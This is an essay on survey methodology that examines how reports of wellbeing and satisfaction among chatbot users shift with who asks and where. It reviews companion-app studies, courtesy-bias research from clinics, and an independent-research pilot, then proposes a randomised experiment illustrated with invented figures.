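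People who used AI most for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. But people who talk openly about their feelings may also say more in an interview, which gives them more chances to mention both emotional support and fear of dependence. Anthropic could check this by comparing interviews of similar length.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Participants in Africa and South Asia were twice as likely as Europeans and Americans to say that nothing about AI worried them. They may be more hopeful because AI gives them access to teaching or business help that they otherwise lack. But if people in some countries are more reluctant to criticise a host or an interviewer, politeness could account for part of the gap.

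### Replika and Wysa

Surveys of companion app users often ask what the app has done for them. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app. They recruited the students from a list of the app's users and included only those who had used it for more than a month. Thirty students (3%) said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

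The students volunteered the claim that Replika had saved their lives, so a leading question can't explain it, and there is little reason to doubt that they believed it. But gratitude could make them too certain about what they would otherwise have done. Students whom Replika upset or bored had probably stopped using it within a month, so the survey probably missed them, and it had no comparison group. The survey is good evidence that some users feel Replika saved their lives, but weak evidence about whether the app reduces suicide overall.

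Users of Wysa, a mental-health chatbot, rated their symptoms instead of the app. In *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being* (2018), Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian, two of whom worked for Wysa's maker, studied 129 people who had twice completed a standard depression questionnaire inside the app. Scores range from 0 to 27, and higher scores mean worse symptoms. The 108 people who also used Wysa between the two questionnaires improved by an average of 5.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the 21 who used it only on the days they answered.

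The 21 light users improved by 3.5 points even though they had barely used the app. Much of that improvement probably came from initial elevation, or from ordinary recovery after signing up at a bad time. The same causes would have contributed to the heavier users' 5.8 points, so a before-and-after score can prove little about the app's effect.

The remaining difference of 2.3 points is a better estimate of the effect of using Wysa, but people chose how much to use it. Those who were already recovering may have had more energy to continue, and those who had grown fond of the chatbot may have reported milder symptoms to it. The groups were also very uneven. The researchers found a significant difference when they compared the ranks of the scores (*p* = 0.03), but an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference between the averages runs from about −0.7 to 5.4 points.

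Users also left comments about Wysa in the app, and 67.7% of the comments described it as helpful and encouraging. Politeness and gratitude could most easily have inflated this figure, because people gave their opinions of the chatbot while using it, and those with nothing positive to say could close it without commenting.

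## How answers change when someone independent asks

Wysa's users gave their opinions of the chatbot to the chatbot itself. If a university had emailed the same people a week later, not only the asker but also the place, the time and the readers would have been different. Any of these changes could have altered what they wrote. An outside body can take over five parts of a company's survey, and handing over each part addresses different problems.

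| Part that moves outside the company | What this can remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the question | Politeness towards the assistant, and guesses about what the company hopes to hear | Gratitude, and guesses about what the outsider hopes to hear |
| The channel | The glow of a chat that has just ended, and the loss of people who have stopped using the product | Caution, if users think the company will still see their answers |
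| Access to individual answers | Fear that a low rating will change the assistant or reach an employer | Embarrassment about telling anyone |
| Choosing whom to invite | A sample tilted towards the company's keenest users | People's own decisions about whether to reply |
| Analysis and publication | Selective reporting of flattering results | Every distortion already in the answers |

Many surveys change only some of the five. The user with the landlord letter might get a university's questions in a pop-up inside the company's app, or the company's questions from an outside polling firm. The most direct evidence on such arrangements comes from health care, where researchers have asked patients the same questions at the clinic and at home.

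### Patients at the clinic and at home

Patients may not want to criticise a nurse while she can hear them. Glick (2009), in *How reliable are surveys of client satisfaction with healthcare services?*, compared two surveys in Madagascar with identical questions about local health centres. Patients answered one as they left the centre, and people answered the other at home as part of a household survey. Those leaving the centre gave much more favourable answers about how staff had treated them and how good the consultation was. Their answers about the building and its supplies showed no such bias.

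Courtesy would produce this pattern, because patients can mention that the clinic has run out of bandages without insulting anyone. But staff who know that interviewers are at the door may also treat patients more kindly that day, even though they can't repair the roof at short notice. Patients would then be accurately describing an unusually good visit. Glick considered the household survey less prone to both problems.

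Das and Sohnesen (2006), in *Patient satisfaction, doctor effort, and interview location*, found a gap in the same direction in Paraguay. Patients interviewed at home within a week after a visit reported significantly lower satisfaction than those interviewed at the clinic.

*Does courtesy bias affect how clients report on objective and subjective measures* (2018) measured such gaps among 2,807 women in Pakistan who had received family planning services from Marie Stopes Society, a non-profit organisation. An independent research firm interviewed half of them as they left the clinic and the other half at home within three days. Citing Glick, the researchers had planned for a gap of 15 percentage points, with 76% of answers favourable at the clinic and 61% at home.

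The table shows the clear differences. An odds ratio above 1 means women gave better reports when they were leaving than at home. The last column shows what the ratio would mean for a question on which 70% of women would give a good report at home.

| Service | Subject of the questions | Odds ratio (95% interval) | 70% at home becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own clinics | Manner of staff | 2.14 (1.18 to 3.85) | 83% |
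| The organisation's own clinics | Information given | 2.07 (1.01 to 4.24) | 83% |
| Partner centres run by local providers | Satisfaction with the facility | 1.33 (1.03 to 1.72) | 76% |
| Partner centres run by local providers | Satisfaction with care | 1.43 (1.12 to 1.84) | 77% |
| Partner centres run by local providers | Information given | 1.56 (1.12 to 2.18) | 78% |
| Outreach camps | Manner of staff | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.36) | 17% |
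| Outreach camps | Information given | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.68) | 19% |

The same outside firm asked the questions privately in both places, but the answers still differed. A university that surveys users inside a chatbot's app therefore can't assume that the university's name will make them as frank as they would be elsewhere.

Part of the gap may be real. The firm did the home interviews first, without warning the staff, and then stationed interviewers at the facilities, where staff could see them and take more care. The two groups also consisted of different women. Of those interviewed as they left the facilities, 60.7% had recently used modern contraception, compared with 47.1% of those interviewed at home.

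The camps produced the opposite result. A camp might treat 40 women in a day, mostly with long-acting or permanent methods, and the researchers suggested that overcrowding or the after-effects of an anaesthetic had affected what women said as they left. They also suggested that women who had been sterilised felt free to criticise staff they would never need again. That could explain why these women were not polite as they left, but not why they were more complimentary a few days later. If this second suggestion is right, though, a chatbot user who expects to need the assistant tomorrow has more reason to be kind than one who is about to cancel her subscription.

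Surveying patients away from the facility they are rating doesn't always change the results. In *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues (2025) questioned 848 women in Nairobi and Lusaka who had recently given birth. Some answered at a health facility and others by phone, one or two weeks after going home. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more respectful and supportive care.

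| City | At a facility | By phone | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 70.2 | 69.3 | 0.8 (−1.3 to 3.0) |
| Lusaka | 56.8 | 57.5 | 0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) |

Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 or 13 points, so the intervals exclude a courtesy effect larger than roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The wording of the questions may have kept the effect small, because most asked how often something had happened, from never to all the time, which leaves less room for flattery than asking for an opinion. But the Pakistani women's reports of what staff had said and done differed between clinic and home, so factual questions do not always prevent courteous answers. The women in Lusaka who answered at a facility did so a week or two after the birth, when any initial surge of gratitude may have passed. The researchers had also recruited the phone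 group at the facilities, and the comparison would not detect any courtesy that carried over to those women's phone answers.

Removing the interviewer may not be enough either. In *Construction of a questionnaire measuring outpatients' opinion of quality of hospital consultation*, patients who filled in a form at the hospital reported more satisfaction than those who did it at home, even though the researchers took steps to keep the hospital answers anonymous. But only 57% of the hospital group responded, and some of those who didn't were annoyed by a long wait or had a taxi waiting. In *Evaluation of patient satisfaction of an outpatient gastroscopy service*, patients rated the staff's manner and explanations lower in a later phone call than on site, but rated the waiting time for an appointment higher, perhaps because both gratitude and irritation had faded.

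Excluding the camps, the difference between asking on the spot and asking later ranged from zero to about 15 percentage points in these studies. All the studies concern opinions of a service, so they are relevant to how satisfied users say they are with an assistant and how much they say it has helped them. No patients in these comparisons were asked how their lives were going.

### Changing the name on a life satisfaction question

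Smith, Schwarz and colleagues (2006), in *Why are you calling me?*, came close to the experiment a chatbot company would need. Interviewers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease who had visited the University of Pennsylvania's neurology clinic at least three times in two years, and invited them to take part in a short survey about happiness for the university. After each person agreed, a computer chose one of two introductions at random. Some heard that researchers at the university wanted to understand the lives of people in the eastern United States, while others heard that researchers at its Movement Disorders Clinic wanted to understand the lives of people with Parkinson's disease.

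Everyone then rated their satisfaction with their life as a whole, and with their health, from 1 to 10. The life question came first in the first experiment, and the health question came first in the second. The table gives the average life satisfaction ratings, with intervals calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| First question | People | University named | Clinic named | Difference (95% interval) |
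|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 151 | 7.10 | 6.79 | −0.31 (−0.99 to 0.37) |
| Health | 98 | 7.44 | 6.58 | −0.86 (−1.69 to −0.03) |

In both comparisons, these patients rated their lives lower when the clinic asked, the opposite of what politeness or gratitude would predict. They knew the clinic far better than a survey team studying the eastern United States, and might have wanted to tell it that they were doing well. Only the second difference was significant, and only barely.

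The introductions gave different purposes as well as different names, and the purpose probably mattered more. Hearing about Parkinson's disease made people think of their health when they judged their lives. In the first experiment, the correlation between life satisfaction and health satisfaction was 0.34 after the general introduction and 0.63 after the one about Parkinson's, so health could account for about 12% of the variation in life satisfaction in the first case and 40% in the second. An average over everyone hides most of this effect because people's ratings shifted in opposite directions depending on how they felt about their health. Those who were unhappy with their health rated their lives at 5.77 if the introduction mentioned the disease and 6.65 if it didn't. Those who were happier with their health gave ratings of 8.06 and 7.56, although that difference could be due to chance.

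A reminder can't easily explain the gap in the second experiment, since everyone had just answered a question about their health. One of the groups had fewer than 50 people, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

The result about correlations may matter more to AI researchers than the averages. A university that introduces its survey as a study of "AI companions and loneliness" could make users think about the chatbot when they judge their lives. People who feel ashamed of their evenings with it would then rate their lives lower, and people who are proud of what they have learned from it would rate theirs higher. The survey would therefore show a stronger link between feelings about the chatbot and life ratings than a survey of the same users about everyday life would. An experiment that tests the effect of who is asking has to change the name of the asker while keeping the stated purpose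 the same.

### Players, game companies and academics

Video game researchers had to choose between a company's data and an outsider's independence before AI researchers did, and they have tried combining the two. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski surveyed players from game companies' lists and compared the answers with the companies' records of play. Academics asked about wellbeing and did the analysis, so players had less reason to flatter the company. With the records, the researchers did not have to rely on players' memories of how long they had played, which keen or embarrassed players might misstate.

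In return, they depended on the companies for the list and the records. An outsider who can't see the full list of customers can't independently check who is missing from it. A player invited because a company has her address may also assume that the company will read her reply.

Researchers have also put questions about mood inside a game, *PowerWash Simulator*, in which players clean dirty buildings and vehicles. Prompts during play can record a player's mood in the moment, which an email the next day can't do. But the questions then come through the game rather than an outside channel. They reach only people who are playing, so they miss anyone who got bored and left, and they can't measure how a player feels an hour after switching off. They also interrupt the activity whose effect the researchers want to measure.

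An AI company could copy either arrangement, depending on its question. If it wants to know how people feel during a conversation, a researcher's prompt in the chat is hard to replace. If it wants to know how heavy users' lives are going, an outside survey linked to usage records would work better, provided the outsider draws the sample from the full list of users.

### Outside studies of AI users

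Independent researchers have to find users and measure their use themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. Users who gave companionship as their main reason for use reported lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among those who used the service intensively or told it more about themselves. Across all users, though, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing.

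The researchers asked participants to donate their conversations, and 237, or one in five, did. An outsider's picture of chatbot use depends heavily on the source. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for use, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot, and 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. These figures measure different things, and a single romantic role-play doesn't make someone a companion user. People willing to share private chats may also be unusual. A company's records would show how often people talked, but not what the conversations meant to them.

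The same team followed users over time in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard from 439 of them again about a year later, including 108 who had stopped using the service. A prompt inside the app would have missed those 108 people, about a quarter of the final sample. The outside survey reached them but still lost 63% of the people who had answered the first time.

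People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who were using them more intensively by then reported lower wellbeing. This indirect link was small. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start would be expected to have wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower at the end, or 0.06 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 2. The figures for companionship and self-disclosure were about 0.02 standard deviations.

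Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and this accounted for much of the link. The researchers took this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But they measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing together in the second survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and then turned to chatbots. Controlling for wellbeing a year earlier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

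Anthropic's results showed almost no relationship between use and wellbeing, but the difference between those results and Zhang and colleagues' can't be attributed to who was asking, because the studies differed in other ways. Character.AI offers invented companions, while most people use Claude as an assistant. Anthropic wrote its own questions and had records of use, whereas Zhang and colleagues used items from an established wellbeing questionnaire and relied mainly on what users told them. The samples also differed, and no one assigned users to a company survey or a university one.

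The two Character.AI studies show that results can reverse even when the same team asks about the same product. Intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey, but sustained intensive use was associated with lower wellbeing in the follow-up. The direction changed because the team examined a different question in each analysis. The results also conflict less than they seem to. In a survey of about 2,200 people, like Anthropic's, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so a correlation of −0.03 would be indistinguishable from zero.

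An outside body can also recruit participants and supply the chatbot itself. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar in its trial of personal advice from chatbots, which followed participants' wellbeing afterwards. Such a trial can show how the advice affects people without relying on a company's survey team. It provides weaker evidence about someone who has confided in the same assistant every night for a year, because trial participants have had little time to grow attached to the chatbot. If the trial's results differed from those of a company's survey, the difference would again not measure how much answers depend on who is asking.

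### What Anthropic's pilot handed over

Outside researchers most obviously lack access to conversation records. Anthropic (2026) described its pilot with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR as an attempt to provide some of that access, and it handed over two of the five parts almost completely. The researchers chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions. Their agreements allowed them to publish results inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for users' privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, confidential business information and accuracy. Anthropic also released the data each group received, so other researchers can check their analyses.

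According to *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic picked three groups that it already knew and trusted, paid for the analyses and ran them on its own servers. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves, only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each. Anthropic's staff read every description first and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, mainly where they explained how users had got round the company's safeguards. Staff also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading descriptions.

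That may well have been the right decision, and Anthropic disclosed it, but an outsider can't verify it without access to the conversations. The company's Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share, and the sample excluded customers on business plans.

Oxford's project comes closest to wellbeing, since it concerns how people feel while they use Claude. Early results suggest that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back where it refused or disagreed. But Claude inferred these feelings from the text, and no one asked the users. If the user with the landlord letter types "Perfect, thank you so much!" out of politeness, Claude may count her as pleased. Independent analysts would then be working with data already skewed by politeness. According to Anthropic's guidance, Claude will also find an attitude in every conversation if a question requires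 one, even where the text gives no sign of it.

Each study in the pilot also drew a new sample of conversations, so no one could follow a person from March to September. To study wellbeing, the company would have to let an outside body invite a random sample of users, hold their ratings, and link them to simple figures such as hours of use per week. Neither the company nor the outside body would then need to see both a user's ratings and their conversations.

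### Crossing the asker with the channel

A company and a university that worked together in this way could measure the asker effect directly. They would ask one pool of users, "Overall, how is your life going these days?" on a scale from 0 to 10. They would randomly assign each user to one of four groups, which would differ in whether the question came in the name of the company or the university, and whether users answered it in the app or on an outside website.

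Everything else should stay the same. Every group should get the invitation at the same moment, so that the outside groups aren't answering a day later in a different mood. The stated purpose should be identical, given what happened when Smith and colleagues changed it along with the name. The privacy promise should be identical too, for example that the university will store all the answers and the company will see only averages. If that promise appeared only under the university's name, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of who asks from the effect of who can read the answers.

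Here are invented averages with 4,000 answers in each group:

| Named asker | In the app | On an outside site |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| University | 7.1 | 6.6 |

Reading down each column gives the effect of the asker:

**in the app: 7.2 − 7.1 = 0.1**

**on the outside site: 7.0 − 6.6 = 0.4**

Reading across each row gives the effect of the channel, which is 0.2 points under the company's name and 0.5 under the university's. The interaction is the amount by which one effect depends on the other:

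**0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3**

In this example, the university's name hardly changes users' answers while they are still inside the company's app, perhaps because they assume the company is listening. Changing only the name lowers the average by 0.1 points and changing only the channel lowers it by 0.2, but changing both lowers it by 0.6. A company that tried only the new name would wrongly conclude that independence made little difference.

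The interaction could also go in the opposite direction. If the average were 7.2 when the company asked in the app, 6.7 in each group with one change and 6.6 in the group with both, either change alone would lower the average almost as much as both together, and the company could choose the cheaper one.

With a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error is about 0.09 points for each simple difference in the table and about 0.12 points for the interaction. Reliably detecting an interaction of 0.3 points would take roughly 1,400 answers per group.

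The experiment becomes more useful if the company also splits the groups by use. Suppose that heavy and light users each make up half of every group, with these averages at the two extremes:

| Survey | Heavy users | Light users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, in the app | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| University, outside site | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

Half of the heavy users' apparent advantage in wellbeing depends on how the company asked. This proportion matters if the company wants to claim that people who use its product more are doing better.

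Differences in who replies could bias the comparison. Some people will drop out if they have to click through to another website, and those who continue may be unusually contented or unusually cross. Smith and colleagues addressed part of this problem by asking people to take part before the computer chose which introduction they would see. A company could likewise invite everyone to "a one-minute survey about your life" and assign them to groups only after they accept. It could then use its records to check whether the people who finished in each group had used the product equally. Holding back details makes a survey less open. Smith and colleagues told the patients in the general group afterwards why they had been chosen, and two of them withdrew their answers.

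The experiment also doesn't show which of the four averages is right. Users may be less polite on the university's site, or they may be gloomier because its name makes the question feel like a medical check. The lower figure deserves more trust only if we have reason to think people were franker there, for example if more of them also admitted to something embarrassing.

### What an outside asker brings along

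Respondents try to work out what an outsider wants to know, just as they do with a company. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Norenzayan and Schwarz in which students read about a postal worker who had killed former colleagues after losing his job, then explained why it had happened. They wrote more about his character when the letterhead named an Institute for Personality Research, and more about his circumstances when it named an Institute for Social Research. The students seem to have been trying to give a useful answer, not necessarily to flatter anyone.

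A chatbot user who gets a questionnaire from a centre for research on digital addiction may search her week for signs of addiction. The centre's name can also change whom she compares herself with. If she believes the survey is about lonely people who talk to chatbots, she may decide that she is doing well by those standards and rate her life higher than she would in a survey of the general public. A plain university name and a general purpose would give her fewer cues, and the independent researcher could test for any remaining effect with the "higher" and "lower" messages that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth devised.

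Outside researchers also get fewer replies once people have gone home. In Nairobi, every eligible woman answered at the facility, compared with 91% by phone. In Lusaka, 96% answered at the facility and 81% by phone. Those women had already met the researchers and agreed to the call. A user who gets an unexpected email about her wellbeing from an unfamiliar university may think it's a scam, and the company can't vouch for it without linking itself to the survey again.

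Some users will stay loyal to a product no matter who asks about it. The Pakistani researchers found no clear difference in how women at the small partner centres described the staff's manner when asked at the clinic and at home. One explanation they offered was that everyone in a village knows the provider, so women may hold back criticism at home too. Someone who has talked through a divorce with an assistant every night may be as reluctant to criticise it to a university as to the company that makes it.
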